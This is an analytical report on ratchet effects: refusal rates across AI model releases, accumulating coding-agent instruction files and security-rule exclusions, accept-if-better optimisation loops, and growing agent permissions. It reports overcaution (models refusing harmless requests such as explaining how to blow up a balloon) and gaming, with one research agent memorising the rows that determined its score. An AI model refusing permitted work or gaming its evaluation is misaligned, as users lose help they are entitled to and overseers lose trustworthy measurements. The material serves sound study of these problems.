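| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.3% | 0.5% |

In the chat service, refusals of harmless requests fell with each release. Fable 5.1 refused about 40 percent fewer than Fable 5 and did not help with harmful requests more often. Through the API, it refused no harmless requests but helped with harmful ones more often, the opposite of what a ratchet would produce. Anthropic notes that its grading is strict and that many of the model's answers to these harmful requests discouraged what the user had asked about.

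The series is short, and the prompts cover general sensitive topics, not protein design. An older comparison, in Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card*, found that Opus 4 refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests and Opus 4.1 refused 0.08 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Anthropic has revised its tests since then, so these figures can't be added to the start of the series. Still, they suggest that if Claude has become stricter about biology, the change is largely in the filters around it.

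### Grading the answer instead of the question

OpenAI changed its training in 2025 in a way that should reduce flat refusals. Its older models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the new method, introduced with GPT-5, which scores the answer instead. Answers that break the safety rules lose reward, with larger penalties for serious violations. Safe answers earn reward for being helpful, which can mean doing part of the task or explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

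OpenAI compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, an earlier model trained to either comply or refuse. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher on both safety and helpfulness, and its unsafe answers were less harmful. OpenAI also reports gains in controlled experiments, which are better evidence about the training method because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

The helpfulness scores cover only safe answers, which can favor the more cautious model. Suppose o3 answers five of ten requests in full, for 4 points each, and refuses five, for 1 point each. Its average is 2.5. If two of the full answers are unsafe and are excluded, the average falls to about 2.1. A model that gives a cautious partial answer to all ten, for 2.3 points each, would look more helpful than o3, even though it gave users less help across the ten requests.

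In OpenAI's own example, a user asks for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a small firework charge. The older model calculated the figures, while GPT-5 declined to give them and offered a checklist and a circuit model without numbers. Someone planning a legitimate display would get less help from the newer model, though its answer may well be the right one.

OpenAI's models still give flat refusals. In *RefusalBench*, the later GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent of the benign prompts and only 51.9 percent of the borderline ones, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused 4.3 percent of the benign ones. An outside filter could be responsible here too. The benchmark records partial answers separately. If it counted only flat refusals, every change from a refusal to a vague answer would look like progress.

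In small open models, the wording of the training examples strongly affects how often the model refuses harmless questions. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, noticed that most sample refusals open with a stock apology and then give a reason. They trained models on ordinary instructions plus 256 safety examples, with and without the apology. On a test of harmless questions that contain alarming words, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39 percent when trained with the apology and 71 percent when trained without it. The version trained with the apology refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Removing the apology left compliance with harmful requests at 2 percent on one test and raised it from 2 to 6 percent on another. The apology seems to teach a model to react to words instead of meaning, so a developer can reduce false refusals considerably by editing the examples, with a small loss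 of safety.

### Does training teach models to deny what they can do?

Training on human feedback may have a one-way effect of its own, though this idea is more speculative. Mary Warzecha's *The Ratchet Effect* (2026), which shares its title with the study of company targets discussed earlier, proposes that models learn to deny abilities they have. If human raters mark down direct claims, for example about a model's own experience, training would push the model towards denial and hedging. The paper predicts that a prompt encouraging denial will then shift the model further than a prompt permitting such claims.

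In a pilot study, the first kind of prompt had 2.96 times the effect of the second in one model and 6.89 times in another. Both ratios exceeded the threshold of 2 that Warzecha had set in advance. A version of Llama with its safety training removed showed no such pattern. This is only a hypothesis, based on one author's work with three small models. The pilot also compared how a given model reacts to different prompts and did not test whether each release is more reluctant than the last. For reluctance to build up across releases, it would have to pass from one model to the next, for instance through training on the earlier model's answers.

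### The record that would settle it

*RefusalBench* could already cover three more releases, since Anthropic has released Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 after version 4.7. Running the same prompts on them would increase the number of comparisons between consecutive releases from two to five. Because most of the prompts are public, the researchers should add new ones of the same kind each time, in case a developer has trained on the old ones.

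They should also retest the old models every month. The model stays the same between tests, so if Opus 4.5 begins to refuse more, the cause must be the filter or other settings around it, not greater capability. Anthropic, or an outside evaluator with special access, would also need to run each model with its filters off. The developer would have to publish the dates of reported misses and false blocks, along with every change to the filter.

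| Refusals of the same harmless prompts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rise after reported misses and stay up, on old models too | A ratchet in the filter |
| Rise only on more capable models | A response to the higher cost of a miss |
| Rise after a miss, then fall as the filter improves | A restoring force that works with a delay |
| Rise even with the filters off | The training of the model itself |

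Fable's cybersecurity filter fits the third row of the table so far. The biology filter loosened for everyday questions, but either of the first two rows could still apply to protein design. Only a test on a model whose abilities have not changed can tell them apart.

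## Why do rules and exemptions pile up?

Rules and exemptions pile up because people easily see the problem that calls for a new one, but seldom trace trouble back to an old one that nobody needs. Three studies from 2026 measured this in files with a full edit history. Two tracked instructions for AI coding tools, and the third tracked exemptions from security alarms. There is fairly good evidence that old entries are harder to delete once people forget the reasons for them, but files also grow fast while the reasons are fresh.

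### Files that grow, shrink and grow again

Programmers who use AI agents to write and edit code often keep a file of standing instructions in the project, which the agent reads at the start of every session. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) collected such files from 1,867 public projects and tracked 247,694 individual instructions from one saved edit to the next.

On average, the number of instructions more than tripled, peaking at 226 percent above the first version. The median file grew by only 19 percent, so much of that average comes from files that grew many times over. Of the projects with more than one version, 64.3 percent gained instructions overall and 26.6 percent lost some. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) also cites an earlier finding that most instruction files for Cursor, another coding tool, never changed.

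Maintainers seldom removed instructions one at a time. About two thirds of removals happened in edits that deleted at least three quarters of a file. In 52 files with a long enough record before and after the first such rewrite, the rewrite cut the median file by 73.1 percent. These files had been growing by 2.8 percent per edit and afterwards grew by 4.8 percent, which would return them to their old size in about 28 edits. If any edit that deletes a quarter of a file counts as a rewrite, the files still grow again afterwards, but no faster than before.

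### Why an old instruction is hard to delete

Chakrabarti's explanation is imperfect recall. Maintainers no longer know why an instruction is there, so they can't tell whether it is safe to delete.

Testing is a poor way to find out whether an instruction can be deleted when nobody remembers why it was added. Two instructions may prevent the same mistake, so deleting either one changes nothing, but deleting both brings the mistake back. Ruling out every such overlap means testing every combination of instructions, and a file with 39 instructions, the median at the end of the study, has about 550 billion combinations. Someone who knows what problem an instruction was meant to solve only has to check whether that problem still exists.

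In the model, the chance that the next edit deletes an instruction is

$$h(a) = s\,e^{-ba}$$

where *a* is the instruction's age in edits, *s* is the chance that it is surplus, and *b* is the rate at which people forget the reason for it. The best fit has *s* at 0.072 and *b* at 0.222, so the chance of deletion halves about every three edits. It is 5.8 percent at the first edit after the instruction appears and 0.8 percent at the tenth. Adding up these chances over an unlimited number of edits, 74.5 percent of instructions would never be deleted individually.

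A constant chance of deletion would act as a restoring force, because a longer file would lose more instructions at each edit. Suppose maintainers add four instructions per edit. If every instruction always had a 5.8 percent chance of deletion, the file would level off at about 69 instructions. When the chance fades instead, three of every four new instructions stay for good, so the file grows by about three per edit until someone rewrites it.

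Chakrabarti tests four other explanations for the same histories.

| Rival explanation | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements go out of date | Older instructions are deleted more often | They are deleted less often |
| The project moves on to other concerns | Older instructions are deleted more often | They are deleted less often |
| Fragile instructions go early and sturdy ones remain | A model that mixes the two fits well | In the main analysis it fits worse than a constant chance |
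| Maintainers have a fixed amount of time for a growing file | Deletions per edit stay level | Deletions rise, but more slowly than the file grows |

The third rival explanation is harder to dismiss than the main analysis suggests. When the projects are combined differently, the mixed model accounts for 54 percent of the variation in deletion rates by age, compared with 66 percent for the forgetting model. The fourth explanation probably accounts for part of the pattern, although older instructions are less likely to be deleted even in files of the same size. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. That fits the forgetting model, but they may simply feel freer to delete what they wrote.

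### Maintainers with no memory

An experiment by Chakrabarti gives firmer evidence, though its maintainers were AI models. Chakrabarti started from IFEval, a set of tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas. He hid the requirements from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which had to work out suitable instructions from vague complaints, such as an answer having the wrong number of sentences. In each of 51 rounds, a copy of the model with no memory of earlier rounds could add or delete instructions.

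Some copies could also leave comments for the next copy. Each comment recorded the failure that led to an instruction, a guess at the hidden requirement, and what would prove the guess wrong. The model that carried out the instructions never saw the comments. The table gives averages over 184 tasks, with one run per task.

| Comments available to the maintainer | Instructions at the end | Excess over the reference list | Requirements met |
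|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 211% | 44.0% |
| Generic and irrelevant | 5.3 | 148% | 42.6% |
| Reasons for each instruction | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

The maintainers differed only in the comments they could write and read, so losing those comments caused the growth here. The effect may be smaller among people, who remember something from one week to the next and can look through old edits. The model had only the comments to show what it had already tried. The reference lists were also short, averaging 2.2 instructions.

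The form of the comments mattered. In a shorter test, lists maintained with free-form notes ended 84 percent too long, the same as lists with no comments. In another test, comments from unrelated tasks kept the lists as short as the correct comments did, but the answers met 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements, so a short list doesn't prove that someone removed the right things.

### What surplus rules cost

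To measure the harm from surplus instructions in real projects, Chakrabarti took 11 instruction files that their maintainers had later rewritten. One AI model reconstructed the reason for each instruction from the project's history, and another pruned the old file with or without those reasons. A coding agent then attempted 37 real tasks with each version, and two AI judges checked whether the agent followed the instructions the maintainers had kept.

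| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Applicable instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the maintainers' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by AI without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by AI with reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Chakrabarti reports a 17.7 percent improvement, but that compares the last row with the other shortened files. Compared with leaving the file alone, the gain is 2.1 points, or about 5 percent, which could be chance with only 11 files. The maintainers' own rewrites lost about 4.5 points. In this small sample, careless cutting did more harm than leaving the surplus in.

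McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, found no drop in compliance as files got longer. McMillan told agents to begin every new function with a fixed comment, and placed this instruction in files of 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines. The agents complied 60.0, 65.2, 67.7 and 64.0 percent of the time, differences small enough to be chance. The study tested one very simple instruction surrounded by padding, so it provides little evidence about files in which hundreds of rules apply to the same work.

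A rule that has become false can do more damage than one that is just unnecessary. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a line telling the agent to use a certain command for progress messages. Although it is worded as an order, the line describes the code as it was when someone wrote the line. The wording stays the same after the code changes, and Anthropic's Claude Code presents the line to the model as an instruction that overrides default behavior.

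### Exclusions in security rules

A detection rule raises an alert when a computer's logs show signs of an attack. If it keeps flagging something harmless, a maintainer can add an exclusion so that the rule ignores that case. One rule in SigmaHQ, a large public collection, flags the deletion of important scheduled tasks. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus program delete and recreate such tasks, so in 2022 a maintainer excluded deletions by the computer's own account.

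In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) analyzed 8,234 revisions to 2,355 SigmaHQ rules over nine years. Using a program, they found 1,642 revisions that added exclusions and 304 that removed them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended with more than they started with and 37 with fewer. An estimated 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years.

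The program makes mistakes, but probably not enough to change the overall finding. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and confirmed 48 of the 58 added exclusions that could be judged. More than a fifth of the whole sample was too unclear to judge, and no one else repeated the check.

Each exclusion removes a little protection, and many would be easy to exploit. Among exclusions based on a file's location or name, 64.1 percent apply to any program with the right file name, and an attacker can give a program that name without special access.

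Exclusions can pile up without the rules as a whole protecting less than they used to, because a maintainer can also widen a rule by giving it new signs of attack to look for. The 304 revisions are only those that withdrew exclusions, so they leave out this widening. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, studied the same collection and used an AI model, GPT-5, to label the purpose of each revision. GPT-5 labeled 41.3 percent as widening coverage and 30.2 percent as reducing false alarms. The exclusions clearly drift in one direction, but whether detection does too depends on how much each kind of revision changes it, which neither study measures.

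### False alarms arrive and missed attacks don't

Exclusions that silence alerts pile up because maintainers hear about false alarms more often than missed attacks. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite a security center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 percent were real attacks and 49 percent were legitimate activity that matched a rule. At 100,000 alerts a day, that is 10 attacks and 49,000 false alarms, each of which gives the maintainer a reason to add an exclusion. An attack that a rule misses raises no alert, so nobody complains about the rule unless someone discovers the attack another way.

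A safety filter operator who hears mostly about misses has the opposite bias and tightens the threshold. Both systems move away from the error that people report.

The edit records support this account. Words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appear in 30.9 percent of the messages maintainers wrote when adding exclusions, 15.6 percent of those for withdrawing them and 3.0 percent of the rest. Long and Evans found that a second fix for false alarms typically came 32 days after the first, while a second widening of coverage took 125 days. They suggest that maintainers patch false alarms as reports come in and widen rules as researchers discover new threats, which means maintainers do learn about missed attacks, but late.

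An exclusion also stops the alerts that might have led someone to reconsider it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that this explains how long exclusions last, but they did not measure it. The explanation fits their finding that 76 percent of withdrawals came within a year, after which exclusions were almost never changed.

Some exemptions postpone a real problem rather than correct a false alarm. Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) studied warnings from tools that check code for likely defects in *Quieting the Static*. Only a small share of the warnings that programmers had switched off were false alarms, and many of the others pointed to real problems left for later.

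Instruction files grow for much the same reason as exclusion lists. People can see when an agent makes a mistake, but not when a rule stops being useful. In a survey of 99 developers by Cai and colleagues, 78 percent said they change rules to correct AI errors, typically by adding a prohibition. The additions often work. In 160 cases the researchers checked, the share of project files complying with a rule rose from 49 to 72 percent after someone added or changed it.

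### A cap that moved the text elsewhere

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes 41 days in one private project containing the author's job search, language study and household paperwork. Three AI agents worked in it under shared rules. The author's policy was to turn every mistake that might recur into a written rule or an automatic check, and to log the reason. The project had no automatic way to retire old rules.

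The main rule file, which the agents load in every session, grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. The author then added a check that rejects any edit that would push the file over a size limit.

| Day | Words in the main file | Words of rules in all files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 916 | 4,921 |
| 14, before the cap | 3,543 | |
| 14, after the cap | 1,927 | |
| 18 | | 17,366 |
| 20, after a manual cut | | 11,877 |
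| 41 | 1,435 | 15,122 |

The capped file stayed within its limit, but rules moved into other files that the agents open only for certain tasks. This was not entirely an evasion, since the companies that make these agents recommend it to keep each session's reading short. Total rule text kept growing, and after the author cut it by 32 percent on day 20, it grew by another 27 percent.

Total text grew by about 690 words a day before the cut and about 155 a day after it. Six weeks of data from one project aren't enough to tell whether the cut, the cap or a shortage of new mistakes slowed the growth.

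### Forgetting, caution and complaints

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because the number of rules in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's project more than tripled in 18 days, even though the project had one owner and a log of reasons. The project had a policy of adding a rule after each mistake but no policy for removing one.

Some teams adopt such a policy on purpose. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, describe a Microsoft project that turns every accepted review comment about a repeatable mistake into a rule and rarely removes one. They recorded no repeat of nine kinds of mistake in 74 opportunities, though they had no comparison group without the rules. The number of rules grew from 5 to 10, then 16, then 18 over the first three weeks, and stayed at 18 in the fourth. The common mistakes may have been running out,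 which would mean that growth can stop without anyone deleting rules, but four weeks is too short to be sure.

Caution is a sensible reason to keep a rule if losing a needed rule does much more harm than keeping a useless one, and the damage from the rewrites in Chakrabarti's sample suggests that it can. But caution doesn't explain why the same maintainers who hesitate over a single line will delete three quarters of a file at once. It explains the security exclusions even less well, because someone worried about attacks should want to remove them. If maintainers were acting out of caution, they would also review an exclusion sooner when no other rule covers the same kind of attack. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found no such difference. Of the 71 exclusions without a backup rule, 89 percent were still in force, compared with 86 percent of the others.

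One-sided complaints explain more than the other two causes, since they account for both the additions and their direction. Forgetting then makes the additions hard to reverse. The effects of complaints and forgetting are hard to separate in edit histories, because a rule stays in place whether nobody remembers it or nobody complains about it.

### Expiry dates, recorded reasons and rebuilding

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose giving exclusions an expiry or review date, so that someone would have to decide whether to keep each one. For example, if maintainers add 20 exclusions a year and an annual review drops a fifth of the list, the list levels off at 100. It keeps growing if reviewers renew everything out of habit. None of the three studies tried expiry dates, so how reviewers would behave is unknown.

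If nobody carries out the review, automatic expiry suits exclusions much better than safety rules. When an exclusion lapses, its false alarms return, and someone will notice if they are still a nuisance. But an instruction that prevents a rare, serious accident can lapse without any sign until the accident happens. Chakrabarti likewise advises keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting safety instructions from automatic deletion.

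Recording reasons has the best experimental support, but people rarely do it. Only 0.9 percent of the instructions in Chakrabarti's sample contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". Recording a reason also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In October 2022, a SigmaHQ maintainer excluded every program in the Program Files folder from a rule that can detect preparations for ransomware, and left a comment asking users to replace the folder with the exact programs they needed to exclude. The exclusion was unchanged three and a half years later.

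Periodic rebuilding shortens a file, at the risk of losing rules that still matter. In Chakrabarti's sample, 60 percent of the instructions that maintainers restored had been removed in a rewrite. Frequent smaller revisions may be safer. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tracked the built-in instructions that coding agents send to their models, and found that developers had added 306,176 characters and removed 263,685. One update to Claude Code cut a request from 77,601 characters to 20,380 by replacing 18 tool descriptions with a way to look tools up. Even so, requests grew over time in four agents and shrank in only one.

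A maintainer can also test whether a rule is still needed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi used a newer model to repeat five tasks that had once gone wrong, with and without the fix. The agent completed four, and in three of these the old mistake did not occur even without the fix. Only one of the three cleanly tested a written rule. In the fourth completed task, outdated counts reappeared in the documentation in every run without the automatic check. The author suggests recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to test it again.

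All 30 runs took 10 minutes and cost about $3.55, but three runs per condition are too few to justify deleting a rule. A mistake that happens a fifth of the time has a 51 percent chance of not showing up in three runs. It takes 14 runs to bring that below 5 percent, or about $1.70 per rule at the same price. Removing one rule at a time and repeating the earlier tests after each removal also handles most cases where two rules prevent the same mistake. The first rule can go without harm, and the mistake returns when the maintainer tries to remove the second.

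## Does accepting only apparent improvements create drift?

If an engineer keeps only the changes that seem to help, the recorded progress drifts upward even when none of the changes does anything. The system itself drifts only if the accepted changes also affect something the test doesn't measure. Both problems matter for AI agents that edit code and keep whatever raises a score. In experiments with such agents, the recorded gains were sometimes more than double the gains on other tests, and sometimes almost entirely real.

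### Twenty improvements that improve nothing

Suppose an engineer tries 40 changes to a program, one after another. She measures the program before and after each change, keeps the change if the score rises, and discards it otherwise. None of the changes has any true effect, but each comparison contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

About half of the errors are positive, so about 20 changes pass. The positive half of a standard normal distribution averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, so the log of accepted changes shows a total gain of about 16 points when the true gain is zero. The 20 discarded changes had apparent losses that also add up to about 16 points, but the total excludes them.

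*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in single decisions. People who pick the option with the highest estimated value tend to be disappointed, because a high estimate is partly luck. The paper's simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero, and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The engineer chooses between two options each time, the change and no change. The one that looks better seems to be worth 0.4 on average, so 40 such choices add up to an apparent gain of 16.

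The source of the errors determines whether she can discover the mistake by repeating the test. If the errors vary from run to run, for example because training a model twice gives slightly different results, a second measurement of the final program will show no gain. If they come from the choice of test questions, and she always uses the same ones, each accepted change really raises the score on those questions. The final program will keep scoring 16 points above the original, and she will need new questions to discover that it is no better.

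Many systems measure only the new version and compare it with the stored score of the best version so far. A lucky score then makes the next change harder to accept. If the errors come from the run and each comparison has the same amount of noise, only about three of the 40 changes pass, and the logged gain is about 1.5.

### A cost the test leaves out

Now suppose each accepted change also slows the program slightly, a loss of 0.1 points that the test doesn't measure. The program loses 2 points over 20 accepted changes and another 2 over the next 20. The test doesn't cause this drift, since an engineer who accepted all 40 changes would lose 4 points.

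The test does cause drift if changes that raise the score tend to make something else worse. Suppose 20 of 40 changes each raise the score by 1 and lower reliability by 0.2, and the other 20 do the reverse. Accepting all 40 would leave both unchanged. Even a perfectly accurate measure of the score would not prevent drift, because the test would accept only the 20 changes that raise the score, raising it by 20 and lowering reliability by 4.

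### Research agents and their scores

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized this kind of loop in 2026 with a short program called autoresearch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an agent edits the script that trains a model, trains the model for about five minutes, and keeps the edit if the validation score improves. The guide says this works because the signal is "scalar and unambiguous". But even a clear score can improve for reasons other than the edit.

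Agents also improve their own tools by accepting only changes that appear to help. In *TDAD* (2026), a coding agent revised a tool meant to stop it from breaking existing code. The loop accepted four of 15 changes, and the share of programming tasks solved rose from 12 to 60 percent. Each evaluation used only 5 to 25 tasks, so one lucky result could raise the score by 4 to 20 percentage points. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but it could easily determine whether a small change was accepted.

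*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a copy of Karpathy's loop on four language-model tasks. By round 300, the gain on the loop's own test was 2.0 to 2.6 times the gain on tests the agent never saw. Some of this gap may not be due to luck, because the unseen tests covered different material and a real improvement might carry over only in part. For example, when an agent trained a model on grade-school mathematics, the unseen tests included science questions and harder mathematics.

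Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, compared validation scores with scores on fresh examples of the same kind and found hardly any gap. In one version of the experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. On five classification tasks, the validation score was within 1.9 points of the score on fresh examples. They also found no overfitting in runs of up to several hundred rounds in which the agent received full numerical scores.

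Large validation sets probably helped. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 examples per task. At 90 percent accuracy, a score based on 5,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.4 points. With 500 examples, the number He and colleagues used in one task, the standard error is about three times as large.

Bertran and colleagues offer another explanation, that good strategies are simple. They gave a new agent the training data and a summary of the first agent's strategy. The summary was at most 32 tokens long, which left almost no room for the quirks of a validation set. The new agent came within 5 percent of the first agent's result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

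Agents do overfit if they can see the validation examples and have a reason to exploit them. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means, that score was more than 10 percent better than the score on fresh examples at 38 of 102 checkpoints. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two agents worked in the same loop, and one memorized the rows that determined its score. The memorization stopped once the instructions mentioned a separate test set.

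An inconsistent test can do more harm than a reused one. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that enter data-science competitions. In earlier systems, agents designed their own validation tests, and their results got worse if they ran for too long. The table compares the agents' average percentile rank in 30 competitions under that approach and under a fixed test whose answers they couldn't see.

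| Validation test | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Designed and reported by the agents | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With the fixed test, choosing the final model by the score that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it with unused data, so reusing the test did little harm. Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead blame lucky splits of the data and faulty scoring code. In some cases a bug produced a perfect score, and the agents made no further progress.

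These studies mostly measure how much of a gain is real, and provide little evidence about hidden costs. He and colleagues did measure one side effect, which resembles entropy collapse. The agent kept editing different lines of code, but the number of distinct ideas behind the edits fell by 50 to 70 percent. They suggest that the agent favored a few kinds of edit from the start and that the acceptance test strengthened this tendency. None of their comparison runs accepted edits at random, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the narrowing the test caused.

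### What the remedies cost

The engineer could measure each change several times, or require a minimum gain before accepting it. The table shows the results of both remedies for her 40 useless changes when the errors come from the run. The last column shows how often each rule would accept a useful change with a true effect of 0.5.

| Rule | Useless changes accepted | Gain in the log | Chance of accepting a useful change |
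|---|---|---|---|
| One measurement, any gain | 20 | 16 | 69% |
| One measurement, gain above 1 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 31% |
| One measurement, gain above 2 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 7% |
| Average of 4, any gain | 20 | 8 | 84% |
| Average of 16, gain above 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% |

Repeated measurement makes the log more accurate and keeps more of the useful changes. But half of the useless changes still pass, so any hidden harm accumulates as fast as before. Requiring improvements to exceed a margin stops most useless changes but also rejects many useful ones, and the right margin depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Combining the two methods works best, but it takes 16 times as much measurement per change.

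Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which shrinks each estimate according to how large true effects usually are. If true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the engineer should expect the true gain to be a fifth of the gain she measures. This corrects the log without further tests. But the corrected gains are still positive, so the same changes pass unless she also sets a margin.

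Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, shows why a margin matters even with a separate test. His loop repairs an AI agent's prompts and pipeline, and accepts a repair only if it doesn't lower accuracy on held-out questions. This test caught a lot of overfitting. In one run, accuracy rose by 18 points on the original questions but only 4 on the held-out ones. But the rule had no margin, and in one of five trials the loop accepted several repairs whose effects were within the noise. Accuracy rose by 1 point in that trial and by 5 to 10 in the others. Nakajima proposes a stricter threshold and a rule for stopping once gains level off.

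Stopping makes sense because later changes are harder to judge. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) tested whether a language model could pick which of two proposed changes had improved the score. The model did considerably worse on changes from late in the loop, possibly because more of the late improvements were due to luck, which no judge could predict.

Fresh test data reveals both kinds of error, but it has to be held back from training and becomes less reliable with reuse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set aside 20 percent of their labeled training data. Once an engineer discards changes that fail a fresh test, she is selecting on that test too, and some useless changes will pass it by luck. *SoL-Pi* (2026) limits this by running the final test only on finished candidates and rejecting any that fail, without using the failure to guide further work on them.

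*SoL-Pi* also limits side effects by requiring other capabilities to stay within set tolerances. Such a rule needs a fixed reference point. If each change may lose half a point compared with the previous version, 20 changes can lose 10 points without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the original would catch this loss.

The engineer can also review accepted changes by removing each one in turn and putting it back only if the score falls. Each review removes about half of the useless changes. If the loop adds 20 more useless changes between reviews, the number left after a review levels off at 20, so the reviews act as a restoring force. Each review requires one extra test per change and removes some good changes. A single test would remove a change with a true effect of 0.5 about 31 percent of the time.

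He and colleagues tried a version that uses fewer resources. It reverts the whole program to an earlier state when the gap between scores on the loop's test and a separate test grows too large, which happened about 2.7 times per run. Together with two measures to keep the agent's ideas varied, these reverts raised the share of the gain that carried over to unused tests by 84 percent. A loop can also find useful deletions by itself. The most valuable change in *TDAD* cut the tool's instructions from 107 lines to 20.

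### Permissions that users grant and seldom withdraw

An agent's tools and permissions could accumulate in a similar way. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this a capability ratchet. They argue that selection favors agents that can do more and never those that can do less, so a dangerous tool or permission stays for good. They don't count the tools and permissions that agents gain and lose. But they also argue that selection eliminates safety tools because these tools reduce performance, which implies that agents do lose tools that the score doesn't reward.

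*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) points out that an agent that learns new skills can do more with the permissions it already has, even if the list of permissions stays fixed.

There is more evidence about the people who grant permissions. In early 2026, Claude Code still asked before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for everything. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users did this in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750 sessions. The figures cover accounts less than five months old, so users had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who use the tool that much may have trusted it more from the start. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users, so they hadn't simply stopped supervising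 it.

Standing permissions are spreading too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets Claude Code run certain commands without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything, and the share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Every permission prompt gives users a reason to add a rule, but nothing similar reminds them to delete one. Anthropic doesn't report how many users delete rules, so we can't tell whether permissions only accumulate.

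Users who still approve actions by hand may also pay less attention over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 33.6 percent of the software practitioners surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests, while 22.4 percent refused to give blanket permission. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who knew and cared about the risks were not consistently more careful. Anthropic tested attention directly by showing 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each during a coding session. Testers blocked about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, though none of their own work was at stake.

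Permissions can also shrink. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action so that the user doesn't have to, and it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the same study. Until the user leaves the mode, Claude Code also ignores any permission rule broad enough to let an agent run arbitrary code. Auto mode therefore reduces what an agent can do unchecked, but people also approve fewer actions themselves.

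## How to audit a system for directional bias

An audit for directional bias has to measure movement in both directions, which Anthropic's figures on permission rules do not do. The auditor first chooses one quantity that might drift, such as the share of harmless requests a filter refuses, and one limit that might be causing the drift. Some of the seven tests below need only good records, while others need a copy of the system that nobody depends on.

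### 1. Count how often each side binds, and how much it cuts

For every step, the auditor needs the change the system would have made without the limit and the change it actually made. The difference is what the limit removed, and the auditor adds it up separately for each direction.

Suppose a company limits weekly changes in a price to 2 points in either direction. Over 100 weeks, the upper limit cuts a total of 30 points from increases and the lower limit cuts only 6 from decreases, so together they hold the price down by 24 points. Counting how often each limit applied would not reveal this bias, because each applied 12 times.

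Adding up the weekly shortfalls gives the right total for a cap, but under a rate limit it counts the same missing rise more than once. The log can also miss a limit that people have adapted to. A council that knows it can't cut the library budget may stop proposing cuts, and the rule will then seem never to block anything.

A limit that rarely binds can still matter, as clipping did in the random-reward experiments, so a low count alone doesn't rule it out as a cause.

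### 2. Feed in input with no signal

If a system's output drifts when its inputs should produce no net change, something inside the system is biased. The Vancouver exchange could have tested its index program on 3,000 invented price changes that cancelled out exactly. The index should have returned to its starting value, but it would have lost about 1.35 points.

With random input, the auditor has to separate drift from chance. After 100 steps, the position of a random walk with steps of +1 and −1 and no cap has a standard deviation of 10. One run that ends at −25 is 2.5 standard deviations from zero, which is suspicious. If four runs average −25, their average is five standard deviations from zero, because averaging four runs halves the standard deviation.

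The test input must contain no signal but vary as much as real input. A test with steady wage growth of 4 percent would miss the triple lock's drift, which occurs only when growth varies or is low. If the test uses random rewards, the advantages should also be symmetric about zero, as Park and colleagues assume, so that neither direction starts with larger updates.

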